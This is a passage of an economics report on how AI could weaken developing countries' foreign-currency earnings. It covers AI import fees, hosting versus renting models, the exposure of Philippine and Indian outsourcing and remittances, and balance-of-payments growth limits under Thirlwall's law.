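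Suppliers may also raise their prices. Four American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) received 96% of what businesses outside China spent on direct access to language models in 2025. Some of today's low prices look like an attempt to win customers. Outlook Business' *Cheaper Foreign AI Subscriptions Could Deepen Market Dominance* reports that OpenAI offered Indians a free year of its 399-rupee monthly plan, and that India's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, warned that such cheap subscriptions make it harder for latecomers to compete. Rishi Bal, who runs the Indian developer BharatGen, told Business Today (2026) that foreign firms were in effect "dumping" AI in India.

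If so, India is getting cheap imports, which helps its balance of payments for now. The danger is that suppliers will raise prices after local competitors have given up and firms have let their staff go. How far they could raise them depends on what else customers can use. Quach and Huang point out that several developers, including China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, have taken turns offering the best performance for the price. Individuals can switch easily, but firms that have built AI into their systems face higher costs of switching.

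### Renting a model or hosting one

The main alternative to renting is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. After that, the developer cannot withdraw it or raise its price. In June 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind the best closed ones. That lag matters for frontier research but much less for answering bank customers' questions about their accounts.

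Running a large model takes expensive hardware. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models each need about 671 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips just to hold their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has enough. Such a server costs 40 to 50 million rupees in India, or about half a million dollars, according to The Core's *India's Data Centre Boom Leaves Startups And MSMEs Behind* (2026). Import duty makes hardware there 25 to 30% more expensive than elsewhere, but the duty goes to the Indian government, so the foreign-currency cost is around $400,000.

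Suppose the server lasts five years and needs another $100,000 of imported parts and fuel over that time. Hosting then costs the country $500,000 in foreign currency, however much people use the server. Suppose also that a foreign supplier would charge $300,000 a year, at today's prices, for the work the server can do at full capacity.

| Foreign currency spent over five years | Server fully busy | Server half busy |
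|---|---|---|
| Rent, prices stay the same | $1,500,000 | $750,000 |
| Rent, prices halve every year | $581,000 | $291,000 |
| Host | $500,000 | $500,000 |

If prices stay the same, hosting saves a lot of foreign currency. If they halve every year, which is slightly slower than the recent fall, hosting saves only $81,000 on a server that is always busy and loses $209,000 on one that is half busy. The buyer of a server pays today's price for five years of computing, while a renter benefits from each price cut. Falling prices may reduce the savings from hosting by less than this, because some of the cuts come from more efficient models, which the owner of a server can often download too.

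Hosting also brings payments earlier. The country spends $400,000 in the first year, compared with $300,000 or less for renting, so hosting is a poor choice during a dollar shortage. It makes more sense for large, steady users such as banks, phone companies and tax offices, or for a shared national service that can keep its servers busy.

A firm that hosts a model pays import duty on its servers, and also pays for electricity, premises and engineers. Most of that money stays in the country, but it is still a cost to the firm, so some firms will rent even where hosting would save foreign currency. A government that wants them to host could remove the duty, although it would lose the revenue.

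Small models avoid most of these costs because they can run on ordinary computers or phones. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) recommends such "small AI" as an affordable option for developing countries. Small models can save foreign currency wherever they do the job well enough, but they are unlikely to match large models on long and complicated office work.

### What local data centres keep at home

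Domestic data centres keep some AI spending in the country, as many governments hope. Local firms earn money from construction, land and electricity, but payments for chips, software and models go abroad. The Core notes that an Indian company that buys Microsoft's cloud service from a data centre in India still pays Microsoft's global dollar price. Using a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google also means paying an American company, wherever the model runs. Indian start-ups that build products on these models receive 90 to 95% of their bills in dollars.

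Billing in local money does not by itself remove the need for dollars. OpenAI charges Indians in rupees, but it will exchange most of those rupees for dollars. E2E Networks, an Indian company with a cluster of 2,048 H200 chips, charges 249 rupees an hour for the older H100 chip. Its profits and wages can stay in India, so a customer who switches to it from a foreign cloud saves the country some foreign currency. But E2E still needs dollars to buy chips, and Agarwal expects that data centres will have to replace theirs every five to seven years.

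A country could also train its own models, but the most advanced ones require many imported chips. The computing for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost an estimated $388 million. Despite its large software industry, India built only two of the 257 models on sale worldwide in August 2026, according to Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026). Adapting an open-weight model to local languages costs far less than training an advanced model.

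A data centre that serves foreign customers earns foreign currency, and Malaysia and Singapore are regional hubs for this business. But if the operator is foreign, the host country keeps only what the operator spends locally or pays in tax.

### Countries that sell to the AI industry

Some importers of AI earn much more from the boom than they pay in AI fees. Agarwal reports that Taiwan's exports of AI-related products to the United States alone were worth about 14% of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025. South Korea's semiconductor exports reached $44.8 billion in June 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand are among the largest developing-country exporters of chips, server parts and networking equipment. Malaysia exports well over $100 billion of electronics a year, so its estimated payments to OpenAI are less than one day of those exports.

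Estimates of this trade depend heavily on which goods are counted. The WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026) puts trade in "AI-enabling goods" at $4.18 trillion in 2025, about 17% of world trade, but this figure includes raw materials and many parts that also go into other products. The Federal Reserve's narrower list came to $272 billion in the first half of 2025, or about 2% of world trade. Export figures also overstate what a country has left to spend, because a factory that assembles servers must import most of the components.

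Countries without an electronics industry can sell minerals, energy or data. The WTO expects some to become suppliers of critical minerals, and workers in many developing countries already collect and label training data. But the market for this data work is small. Singapore's Economic Development Board cites a forecast of $3.6 billion worldwide for 2025.

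## How much foreign income from outsourcing and remittances could be lost?

The Philippines and India import far more goods than they export, and they pay for most of the difference with outsourcing exports and remittances. Losing either kind of income therefore costs them more than losing the same amount in wages from work for the home market.

| Approximate yearly figures | Philippines | India |
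|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing exports | $40 billion | $246 billion |
| Share of GDP | 8% | 6% |
| Share of foreign earnings | about a quarter | 23% |
| Remittances | $40 billion | $152 billion |
| Share of GDP | 8% | 4% |
| Share of foreign earnings | about a quarter | 14% |
| Goods deficit | $65–70 billion | $337 billion |

Foreign earnings here means all current account receipts. The Philippine outsourcing figure is the industry's 2025 revenue, from *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). Remittances to the Philippines were $29.65 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Magsaysay, *OFW remittances reach $3.2 billion as holiday season nears*, 2026), or about $40 billion a year at that rate.

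India's figures are for the financial year that ended in March 2026. The goods deficit and total earnings come from the Reserve Bank of India's *Developments in India’s Balance of Payments during the Fourth Quarter* (2026). The export figure is an estimate by the technology industry association Nasscom, as reported by Business Standard. Narrower definitions of software exports give about $205 billion.

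India's surplus of $217 billion in services and $144 billion in transfers from abroad more than covered its goods deficit, but interest and profits paid to foreigners left a current account deficit of $25 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. A fairly small fall in outsourcing or remittances would therefore widen the deficit greatly.

### The Philippines: sales and jobs are still growing

Philippine outsourcing firms employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, most of them in call centres and similar back-office work. That part of the industry grew by roughly 60,000 workers to 1.68 million. Economist JC Punongbayan points out in the Straits Times that these totals cannot show how AI has affected employment. Firms may have cut some jobs while adding others, and they might have hired more people without AI.

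Growth has slowed, though. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that revenue grew by 9.2% and employment by 8.2% in 2023. For 2026, the industry expects revenue to grow by 5.3% and employment by 3.6%. Most of the slowdown in hiring has come with slower sales growth, and only a small part from revenue per worker rising faster. AI could also be slowing sales, if it leads clients to send less work abroad, but so could the end of the pandemic boom in remote services.

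In July 2026 the industry association cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The bottom of that range would mean 50,000 fewer jobs than in 2025. The old target was never very realistic. Punongbayan calculates that employment would have had to grow 9.6% a year to reach it from 1.9 million, compared with 3.7% growth in 2025. Reaching the top of the new range would take growth of about 4% a year.

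Some job losses may not appear in the totals for a while. Philippine law lets employers put workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. Ammachchi reports allegations that TTEC, an American call-centre company, put at least 1,500 people on floating status. Former employees blame the loss of a contract with the phone company Verizon, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

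As AI makes each worker faster, the industry will need fewer workers unless clients send enough extra work to make up the difference. One study found that an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, 1.46 million people could do the work of 1.68 million, so clients would have to send 15% more work to save the other 220,000 jobs. However, the assistant in that study only suggested replies to human agents. A system that handles whole calls by itself could replace far more people, and clients would then have to send correspondingly more work to keep everyone employed.

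New workers are likely to be affected first. Punongbayan cites a Stanford study of American payrolls up to June 2026, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The same pattern would be a particular problem for the Philippine industry, which plans to move into more specialised work, such as financial analysis and healthcare administration, because its future specialists now learn the trade by answering simple calls.

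### Steady exports can hide a loss

Rising revenue helps a country short of dollars even if employment is flat, but the figures can overstate how much of the money stays in the country.

Suppose a foreign-owned call centre in Manila earns $100 million a year and pays $60 million of it in wages. It replaces half its workers with AI that costs 30% of their wages. It now pays $30 million in wages and $9 million in AI fees, and makes $21 million more profit. Exports are still $100 million, but if the AI fees go abroad and the owners take the extra profit home, the Philippines has $30 million less foreign currency to spend. A Philippine owner might keep the $21 million in the country, where the government could tax it.

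Clients may also take some of that profit through lower prices. Ammachchi reports that clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours worked. This lets a call centre keep the savings from automation until the contract comes up for renewal. The client can then ask for a discount or switch to a competitor that also uses AI.

### How to tell AI from American trade policy

The United States may soon restrict offshore call centres for reasons unrelated to AI. The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America bill would deny new federal grants and loans to companies that move call-centre work abroad, and would let callers ask for an agent in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, has also proposed ways to bring this work home. None of these measures has taken effect, but Punongbayan thinks clients may already be postponing expansion in the Philippines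 because of them.

American restrictions would reduce calls from American customers but hardly affect work for British or Australian companies, or work such as processing invoices. AI would affect all of these. Comparing employment by client country and type of work should therefore distinguish the two causes better than looking at the industry's total employment.

AI and laws against offshoring can also reinforce each other. An American bank that has to bring its call centre home would pay much higher wages there, which gives it a stronger reason to use AI. The law would then eliminate Filipino jobs without creating many in America.

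### India: exports, hiring and prices

India's technology exports rose by 5.6% in 2025–26, from $233 billion to $246 billion. The industry added 135,000 jobs, an increase of 2.3%, after adding 133,000 the year before. Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, told Business Standard that firms were recruiting less from universities, and that revenue and headcount no longer grew together. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) puts the industry's revenue from AI work at $10–12 billion, or 3–4% of its total revenue of $315 billion.

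India's computer services exports were still growing in the July-September quarter of 2026, when its services surplus rose to $53.9 billion from $50.9 billion a year earlier (IANS, *India's CAD dips to 2 per cent of GDP in July-September quarter*, 2026).

AI has had a clearer effect on prices. The head of HCL, one of India's largest IT firms, expects about 40% of the industry's business to shrink by 3–5% a year because of AI, according to the stockbroker Zerodha. That would reduce the industry's total revenue by 1.2–2% a year. The brokerage Kotak expects a bigger loss of about 3.5% a year, even after counting new work that AI creates, according to Multibagg AI. Kotak thinks the decline will last two or three years, until clients buy enough new services, such as preparing their data for AI, to make up for it.

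Sahi reports that another broker, Motilal Oswal, expects AI to remove 9–12% of IT services revenue over three to four years. This is close to Kotak's figure, since 3.5% a year adds up to about 10% in three years. A 10% loss on exports of $246 billion would be about $25 billion, as much as India's current account deficit in 2025–26. Exports could still grow if clients kept buying enough other work to make up for the loss. But India would have less foreign currency to pay for oil, machinery and AI than it would have had without the loss.

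These forecasts all come from companies in the industry or brokers who advise on their shares, and they differ mainly in how soon new work will arrive. Large outsourcing contracts usually run for several years, so today's exports partly reflect what AI could do when clients signed those contracts. Recent export growth is therefore a poor guide to the late 2020s.

Job forecasts have been less accurate so far. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) forecast that India would lose perhaps half a million jobs in business process outsourcing, such as data entry and claims processing, within three years. One year later, the wider technology industry is still adding jobs, though the forecast covers only part of that industry and has two years left.

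The same article raises a problem for countries that have hardly started exporting outsourced services. Kenya wants a million new outsourcing jobs in five years, and Rwanda has spent more than a decade trying to attract foreign firms that employ people online. If AI does this work instead, the two countries will not gain the exports they expected. Trade statistics will not show this as a loss, but both countries will have less foreign currency than they planned for.

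### Why the rupee fell in 2026

The rupee fell to record lows in 2026 amid worries about the cost of imported energy, inflation, capital outflows and the current account, according to ThePrint, so its fall isn't clear evidence that India was losing its outsourcing business. The war with Iran raised the energy bill, and when oil prices fell during a pause in the fighting, the rupee had its best day in six weeks, with help from the central bank, according to The Core.

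India imported $120 billion more oil products than it exported in 2025–26. If the price of oil rose by 10% and India bought as much as before, its oil deficit would grow by $12 billion a year, almost as much as its technology exports grew in 2025–26. Foreign investors also took a net $16.4 billion out of Indian shares and bonds, including $12 billion in the first three months of 2026.

The current account returned to deficit in the following quarter. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) attributes this to a larger goods deficit, so the services surplus offset a smaller share of it.

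AI may still have contributed to the capital outflows. Indian IT shares fell sharply in February, and foreigners who sold them and took the money home would have weakened the rupee. If investors expect exports to collapse, a currency can fall long before exports do.

### Citrini's imaginary crisis

The fall in IT shares owed a good deal to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the American research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. Written as a memo from June 2028, it described a world economy wrecked by AI. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

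In the scenario, job losses and weak sales reinforce each other. AI agents can write software for little more than the cost of electricity, so foreign clients cancel contracts with Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and Wipro, or demand a 30% discount when they renew. India's services surplus disappears. The rupee falls 18% in four months, and India begins preliminary talks with the IMF.

According to Slashdot (2026), the memo caused Indian IT companies to lose about $10 billion in market value on 24 February. The main index of IT shares fell by as much as 5.3% that day, and the companies lost more than $68 billion in market value over the month.

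India's services surplus would disappear if its services exports fell by $217 billion, or just over half. If the entire drop were in technology exports, they would fall by 88%. The 30% discount, applied to all $246 billion of technology exports, would reduce them by $74 billion, about a third of the surplus.

If the surplus vanished and nothing else changed, the current account deficit would rise to about $242 billion a year, or 6% of GDP. India had roughly $700 billion of reserves in early 2026, enough to cover that deficit for almost three years. The rupee could still fall within months, because lenders and investors would not wait for the reserves to run out. But an 18% fall would not necessarily force India to borrow from the IMF. The rupee lost about a fifth of its value between May and August 2013, when investors expected higher American interest rates, and India recovered without an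 IMF loan.

Mudgill (2026), in *Contract cancellations at TCS, Infosys, Wipro*, also quotes Citrini's scenario, which describes IT services as the largest contributor to India's current account surplus. India usually runs a deficit, so it would enter such a crisis in a slightly weaker position than Citrini assumed.

Singh, in *AI's deflationary impact on India's IT industry*, argues that AI's full effect on the industry will take years to appear. He notes that India's software exports have not fallen in 24 years, even during the financial crisis and the pandemic. But Indian firms benefited in those recessions because clients wanted cheaper ways to get work done, and AI could now be the cheaper option.

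Slashdot's summary adds that Indian firms do much more than supply cheap programmers. According to the bank HSBC, maintaining custom-built software brings in only about 35% of a typical firm's revenue. This makes a total collapse less likely, but losing that 35% would still cost India around $86 billion a year, more than three times its current account deficit. The summary also argues that companies' main systems must behave predictably, whereas AI's answers vary. This is a good reason not to let a chatbot calculate a bank's interest payments, but a weak one against using AI to write software, because a tested program runs the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

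Citadel Securities, a large American trading firm, objected more broadly that Citrini's scenario ignored the fundamentals of macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Economists usually expect a technology that makes production cheaper to raise real incomes, and higher incomes to support demand. This argument applies better to the United States than to India, because most of the gain from replacing Indian contractors with American AI would stay in the United States.

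The forecasts of a 10% loss over three or four years seem a better starting point than the collapse Citrini describes. But these forecasts assume that clients will find new work for people to do. If AI can do most of that work as well, the loss could be several times larger.

### How exposed are remittances?

*The Jagged Global Economy* measures how exposed 141 countries are to AI, first through jobs at home and then through remittances. Exposure means the share of working time that current AI could save. The scores for each occupation come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), whose researchers asked 1,640 Polish workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, which were then used in a model to score the remaining tasks.

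A country's exposure is the average score of its workers' occupations:

national exposure = sum of (workers in each occupation × its score) / all workers.

A country's exposure score is the average of its workers' scores. If half of its workers were clerks scoring 0.6 and half were farmers scoring 0.1, the country would score 0.35. National scores range from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, where many work in finance. The Philippines scores 0.252 and India 0.217. Filipino women score 0.296 and men 0.221, because more women do office and sales work.

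India's low score shows that a measure based on jobs can understate how much foreign currency a country could lose. Only 14% of Indian workers have office or professional jobs. The technology industry employs 5.8 million people, according to the consultancy BCG, or about 1% of the workforce, but it brings in nearly a quarter of India's foreign earnings. India could therefore lose a large part of its exports even if about 99% of its workers kept their jobs.

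To include remittances, the paper looks at the countries they come from. Tajikistan received $6.8 billion in remittances in 2024, equal to 48% of its GDP, and about 79% of its remittances come from Russia. Tajikistan's own score is 0.222, compared with 0.298 for Russia and 0.333 for Germany. Counting these host countries raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300, higher than Russia's.

That adjustment looks too large. A score of 0.300 is about the average for the host countries alone, without Tajikistan's own jobs. Giving remittances a weight of 48%, in line with their ratio to GDP, would produce a score of about 0.26. The table shows the same calculation for Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, where remittances equal about a quarter of GDP and more than 80% of them come from the United States.

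| | Own score | Main host's score | Score with remittances weighted by their ratio to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 0.222 | 0.298 (Russia) | 0.258 |
| Honduras | 0.231 | 0.323 (United States) | 0.254 |
| Guatemala | 0.234 | 0.323 (United States) | 0.256 |
| El Salvador | 0.251 | 0.323 (United States) | 0.269 |

Remittances still raise exposure in all four countries, but only to about the level of Colombia or Mexico. The figures for remittances between countries are also rough. They date from 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the World Bank estimated them from the number of migrants in each country rather than from actual payments.

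None of these scores predicts a loss, because AI that saves time can make a worker either more valuable, as with the call-centre assistant, or unnecessary. The paper finds that people in more exposed countries use AI much more, but this relationship almost disappears after controlling for income and the share of office jobs. The paper does not test whether exposed countries lose jobs or remittances.

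### Which jobs do migrants have?

The host country's average also includes jobs that few migrants do. About 61% of American workers have office or professional jobs, whereas many Hondurans in the United States build houses, clean offices or work in kitchens. Tajiks in Russia often work in construction, transport and deliveries. AI that runs on a computer cannot do physical work such as bricklaying, so these migrants' exposure is probably closer to that of manual workers in their home countries than to the American or Russian average.

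The same is true of many Filipinos abroad. Roughly four in ten temporary overseas workers are in what the statistics agency calls elementary occupations, mostly as domestic workers. Others are nurses and carers. Sailors send about a fifth of all cash remittances. Better robots could eventually threaten some of these jobs, but only if they become cheap and reliable enough to work in homes or on ships.

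Policy Circle's *Remittances growth cushion India’s external account* reports that the Gulf countries' share of India's remittances fell from 47% in 2016–17 to 38% in 2023–24, and that newer migrants earn more than earlier semi-skilled ones. The United States is now the largest source, with about 28%, and many Indians there work in software. If AI replaces programmers, it may reduce India's remittances and technology exports at the same time.

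Migrants with manual jobs could also suffer indirectly. An American accountant who loses her job may cancel a new kitchen that a Guatemalan builder would have fitted. She may also compete with migrants for work in restaurants or care homes. The host country's average exposure to AI gives some indication of this risk, even though it is a poor measure of how exposed the migrants' own jobs are.

### Do migrants send more when times are bad?

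Remittances often rise when families at home need help. In *Are Remittances Insurance?* (2007), Dean Yang and HwaJung Choi studied Philippine households whose incomes changed because of unusual rainfall. Remittances replaced about 60% of lost income among families with a member abroad, while families without migrants got no such help.

A depreciation can make remittances more useful to the families who receive them without bringing the country any more foreign currency. *International Migration, Remittances and Household Investment* (Yang, 2008) uses the 1997 Asian financial crisis, when the Philippine peso fell by different amounts against the currencies of the countries where migrants worked. For every 10% that a migrant's foreign currency rose against the peso, the family received about 6% more pesos, which means the migrant sent about 3.6% less foreign currency.

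Remittances also depend on migrants having jobs. Construction may be hard to automate, but it is very sensitive to a slump. Remittances to Mexico fell by about 15% in 2009, after the American housing market collapsed and put builders out of work. Those to Tajikistan fell by around a third in dollar terms in 2015, as Russia went into recession and the rouble lost much of its value.

The pandemic shows how much remittances depend on host governments. In April 2020 the World Bank expected remittances to low- and middle-income countries to fall by about 20% that year, but they fell by less than 2%. Many migrants had essential jobs, and rich countries spent heavily to keep incomes up. If the United States supported demand in the same way during mass displacement by AI, it would also help families in Guatemala.

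Fear can temporarily raise remittances. In the first half of 2025, remittances to Honduras grew by about a quarter as migrants in the United States worried about deportation. Something similar may have happened in India, where Policy Circle reports "panic transfers" from the Gulf during the Iran war. Receipts from Indians abroad were 28% higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier, but only 3% higher in July to September. Migrants who fear losing their jobs or savings may send money sooner than they otherwise would have.

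Workers' remittances to India came to $110 billion in 2025–26. The $152 billion in transfers shown in the table above also includes gifts and money that Indians abroad withdrew from their Indian bank accounts to spend in India. These withdrawals come from past earnings, so they could continue for a time after migrants lost their jobs.

Indians abroad also lend to their country. In July to September 2026 they put a net $122.8 billion into deposits at Indian banks, about fifty times as much as a year earlier, and India's reserves rose by $74.9 billion. Syed (2026), in *India's CAD At $ 19.2 Bn In Sept Quarter On Primary Income Outflows*, mentions large inflows into foreign-currency accounts. India can use this money to get through a crisis, as it did in 2013, but the banks have to pay it back in foreign currency, so unlike remittances it cannot pay for permanently higher imports.

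Remittances might not make up for AI job losses, mainly because AI would affect many countries at once. A migrant in California can send money when a typhoon hits her family's farm in the Philippines because the typhoon does not affect her own income. But if AI replaces both her job in an insurance office and her brother's call-centre job in Manila, the family loses both incomes.

### The size of a combined loss

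Nobody has a reliable forecast of how much outsourcing or remittance income AI will take away, so the table shows how losses of different sizes would affect the two countries each year.

| Loss | Philippines | India |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of outsourcing exports | $4 billion (0.8% of GDP) | $25 billion (0.6%) |
| Half of outsourcing exports | $20 billion (4.1%) | $123 billion (3.1%) |
| A tenth of remittances | $4 billion (0.8%) | $15 billion (0.4%) |
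| Half of outsourcing and a tenth of remittances | $24 billion (4.9%) | $138 billion (3.5%) |

Losing a tenth of outsourcing income would be in line with the brokers' forecasts for India. A loss of half is far more than they forecast, but it is possible if AI can do most remote work. Remittances would probably fall by less, since so many migrants do physical work.

The losses in the last row would reduce national income by about 16% in the Philippines and 12% in India, assuming an import propensity of 0.3, no extra foreign finance and no change in the exchange rate. These are upper estimates because some outsourcing revenue already leaves the country as profits and software payments, both of which would shrink too. A weaker currency would also help other exporters, such as hotels and clothing factories.

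### The US remittance tax and new migration agreements

Since January 2026 the United States has charged a 1% tax on money that people send abroad if they pay for the transfer with cash, money orders or cashier's cheques. Transfers from American bank accounts and cards are exempt. An early version of the law had a rate of 5%.

In Honduras, for example, remittances from the United States are worth around a fifth of GDP, so even if every sender paid the tax and sent that much less, the country would lose at most about 0.2% of GDP. Many senders can avoid the tax by switching to a bank account or card. Those without legal status may find this harder, and some may turn to informal couriers, whose deliveries the statistics miss. If even one in ten migrants lost their jobs, Honduras would lose about ten times as much as it would from the tax. But the American government has now built a system for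 collecting the tax, so a future Congress could raise the rate quite easily.

Sending more people abroad is one way to replace lost outsourcing income. Rich countries with ageing populations need carers, nurses and builders, and these jobs are harder to automate than office work. Japan has admitted Filipino nurses and carers under a trade agreement since 2009. In 2024, Germany decided to raise the number of visas for skilled Indian workers from 20,000 to 90,000 a year. Such agreements can set the number of places, recognise qualifications in advance and limit what recruiters charge, so that migrants do not spend their first years abroad paying off debts.

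However, it would take a lot of migrants to replace lost outsourcing revenue. Philippine outsourcing earns about $21,000 a year per worker. If a carer abroad sends home $6,000 a year, the Philippines would need about 670,000 more people working abroad to replace a tenth of outsourcing revenue, or $4 billion. Replacing half would take 3.3 million more, and the country now has a little over two million temporary workers overseas. This comparison somewhat understates the value of migration, because some call-centre revenue goes to foreign suppliers and owners, while migrants support themselves abroad with the rest of their pay. But hospitals at home would lose nurses, and many laid-off call-centre workers could not or would not become carers in another country.

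Host countries would also have to agree, and the participants in the IMF's scenario exercise expected these countries to need fewer migrants. Care may be an exception, because the number of old people will keep growing whatever happens to office jobs. But a government with millions of unemployed clerks may prefer to retrain them as carers, even if Filipinos would do the work for less.

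## Do weaker exports cap how fast a country can grow?

In 1979 Anthony Thirlwall argued that most countries cannot grow for long faster than their exports allow. His rule, now called Thirlwall's law, gives a country's balance-of-payments-constrained growth rate, the fastest growth it can sustain without an ever-larger external gap. The formula used so far gives the income a country can sustain in a single year, and Thirlwall's law adds how fast that income can rise. This matters for income support because tax revenue grows roughly in line with income.

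### Deriving the law

Thirlwall (1979), in *The balance of payments constraint as an explanation of international growth*, combines equations for exports, imports and balanced trade. In slightly simplified notation, with all growth rates in percent a year, they are:

exports: x = εz − ar

imports: m = πy + br

balanced trade: x + r = m

Exports (x) grow with foreign incomes (z), but more slowly if the country's prices rise relative to foreign prices (at rate r). Imports (m) grow with the country's own income (y), and faster if its relative prices rise. The price elasticities are a and b, and ε is the income elasticity of exports. The most important term is π, the income elasticity of imports, which is the percentage by which imports grow when national income grows by 1%. The third equation includes r because higher export prices let the country buy more imports.

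Putting the first two equations into the third and solving for income growth gives

y = [εz + (1 − a − b)r] / π.

Thirlwall then assumes that relative prices barely change in the long run, either because competition keeps the prices of traded goods in line or because a depreciation eventually raises domestic prices by the same proportion. This makes r zero and export growth equal to εz, so

growth = export growth / income elasticity of imports.

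If exports grow by 6% a year and the income elasticity of imports is 1.5, income can grow by 4% a year. If income grew by 5%, imports would grow by 7.5% and the external gap would keep widening. Thirlwall's law sets only an upper limit, since a country can grow more slowly and build up a surplus.

### If services exports stop growing

Suppose services make up 40% of a country's exports and grow by 8% a year, while its goods exports grow by 4%. Total exports then grow by 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6% a year. With an elasticity of 1.5, the growth limit is 3.7%. If AI stops services exports from growing, total exports grow by only 2.4% and the limit falls to 1.6%.

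| Growth of services exports | Growth of all exports | Limit with an elasticity of 1.5 | Limit with an elasticity of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5.6% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| 4.5% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 0% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| −5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The second row takes 3.5 percentage points off the growth of services, in line with Kotak's forecast for India's IT industry.

The last column shows how growing use of imported AI could lower the limit further. A country's elasticity is an average across all its imports. If AI fees are 5% of imports and grow by 7.5% for each 1% rise in income, the average rises from 1.5 to 1.8. But firms may buy more AI even if income is flat. If AI fees grew by 20% a year regardless of income, the limit would be 3.2% with growing services exports and 1.0% without. Both limits would then keep falling as AI fees became a larger share of imports.

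Technology exports bring in 23% of India's foreign earnings and grew by 5.6% last year, adding about 1.3 percentage points to growth in those earnings. Outsourcing adds about the same in the Philippines. If the elasticity is 1.5 in both countries, losing this export growth would lower each country's growth limit by about 0.9 percentage points. That would be a serious slowdown, but both economies would still grow.

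### A one-off loss and a lasting slowdown

A one-off loss of exports lowers the income a country can sustain, but income can then grow as fast as before. Slower export growth does little harm at first, but the harm accumulates. The table shows two cases for the same country, starting from an income of $100 billion. In the first, it loses 8% of all its exports at once, and in the second, its services exports stop growing.

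| Sustainable income, billions of dollars | No loss | One-off loss of 8% of exports | Services exports stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 103.7 | 98.1 | 101.6 |
| After 3 years | 111.6 | 105.6 | 104.9 |
| After 10 years | 145.3 | 137.5 | 118.4 |

By the third year, the country with stalled services is worse off. If the government collects 20% of income in taxes, its revenue after ten years is $23.7 billion instead of $29.1 billion. A support programme that looks affordable when the slowdown begins may therefore become too expensive a few years later, even if the number of claimants does not rise.

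The growth limit itself recovers slightly in this example, from 1.6% to 1.8% after ten years, because goods become a larger share of exports.

### What income support does to the limit

Thirlwall's law has no term for transfers. They move money between residents, so they change the limit only if they change what people import or, less directly, what the country exports. Suppose the government takes $5 billion a year from business owners, who would have spent 40% of it on imports, and gives it to displaced workers, who spend 25% of it on imports. The country then spends $750 million less foreign currency on imports each year, which raises the level of income it can sustain.

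Transfers would raise the growth rate only if they lowered the elasticity, which could happen if recipients spent more of any later rise in income on local food and services. A fall in the elasticity from 1.5 to 1.4 would raise the limit on growth from 3.7% to 4%, or from 1.6% to 1.7% if services exports had stalled. If recipients spent it mainly on imported phones and motorbikes, the limit would fall.

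A government can raise growth for a while by borrowing to support demand. Blecker (2024), in *International and Development Economics*, notes that such expansions can work, and may even be necessary, in the short run. In the model, however, they eventually widen the trade deficit and force the government to cut back.

Export growth also limits how fast public spending can grow. As Thirlwall points out in his 2011 survey of the subject, exports are the only kind of demand that pays for the imports that other spending requires. Suppose exports are 30% of income, and spending that does not depend on current income, such as public programmes and some investment, is another 40%. People spend 45 cents of each extra dollar of income on imports and put 25 cents into taxes and savings. A formula in the survey then implies that the spending that does not depend on current income can grow by 2.3% a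 year while exports grow by 5.6%, but by only 1% a year if services exports stall. If income support has to grow faster than that, the rest of this spending must grow more slowly.

### Adding foreign finance and debt

Many developing countries run deficits for years, so Thirlwall and Mohammed Nureldin Hussain added foreign finance to the model in 1982. If exports pay for a share θ of imports and foreign finance, growing at a rate of c, pays for the rest, the limit is

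y = [θx + (1 − θ)c] / π.

This version lets a country borrow more every year without end. Juan Carlos Moreno-Brid fixed that in 1998 by assuming that the deficit grows only as fast as income, which also keeps debt from rising indefinitely relative to income. The limit becomes

y = θx / (π − (1 − θ)).

A later version by Moreno-Brid subtracts interest. If interest payments abroad take up a share s of the foreign currency and grow at a rate of i, then

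y = (θx − si) / (π − (1 − θ + s)).

The table applies all four versions to the example, assuming that exports pay for 90% of imports where there is foreign finance.

| Growth limit | Services exports grow by 8% | Services exports stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced trade | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Foreign finance grows by 10% a year | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Deficit stays the same share of income | 3.6% | 1.5% |
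| Same, with heavy interest payments (s = 0.3, i = 5%) | 3.2% | 0.6% |

A steady deficit lowers the limit on growth slightly, because foreign finance then grows only as fast as income, and exports had been growing faster than that. To keep income growing at 3.7% after services exports stalled, foreign finance would have to grow by 34% a year. It would double about every two and a third years, and few lenders would agree to that for long.

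Debt is much more dangerous for a country whose exports AI is replacing than Thirlwall's example suggests. In that example, exports grow by 10% a year, twice as fast as interest payments. Even heavy interest payments then lower the limit on growth only from 5% to 4.7%, and Thirlwall concludes that they make little difference. But when services exports stall, interest payments grow faster than exports, and the limit falls by a percentage point.

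Foreign finance also seems to have been a poor substitute for exports in the past. Hussain used the 1982 version to compare 29 African countries with 11 Asian ones. The Asian economies grew by 6.6% a year and the African ones by 3.6%, and differences in export growth accounted for nearly all of the gap.

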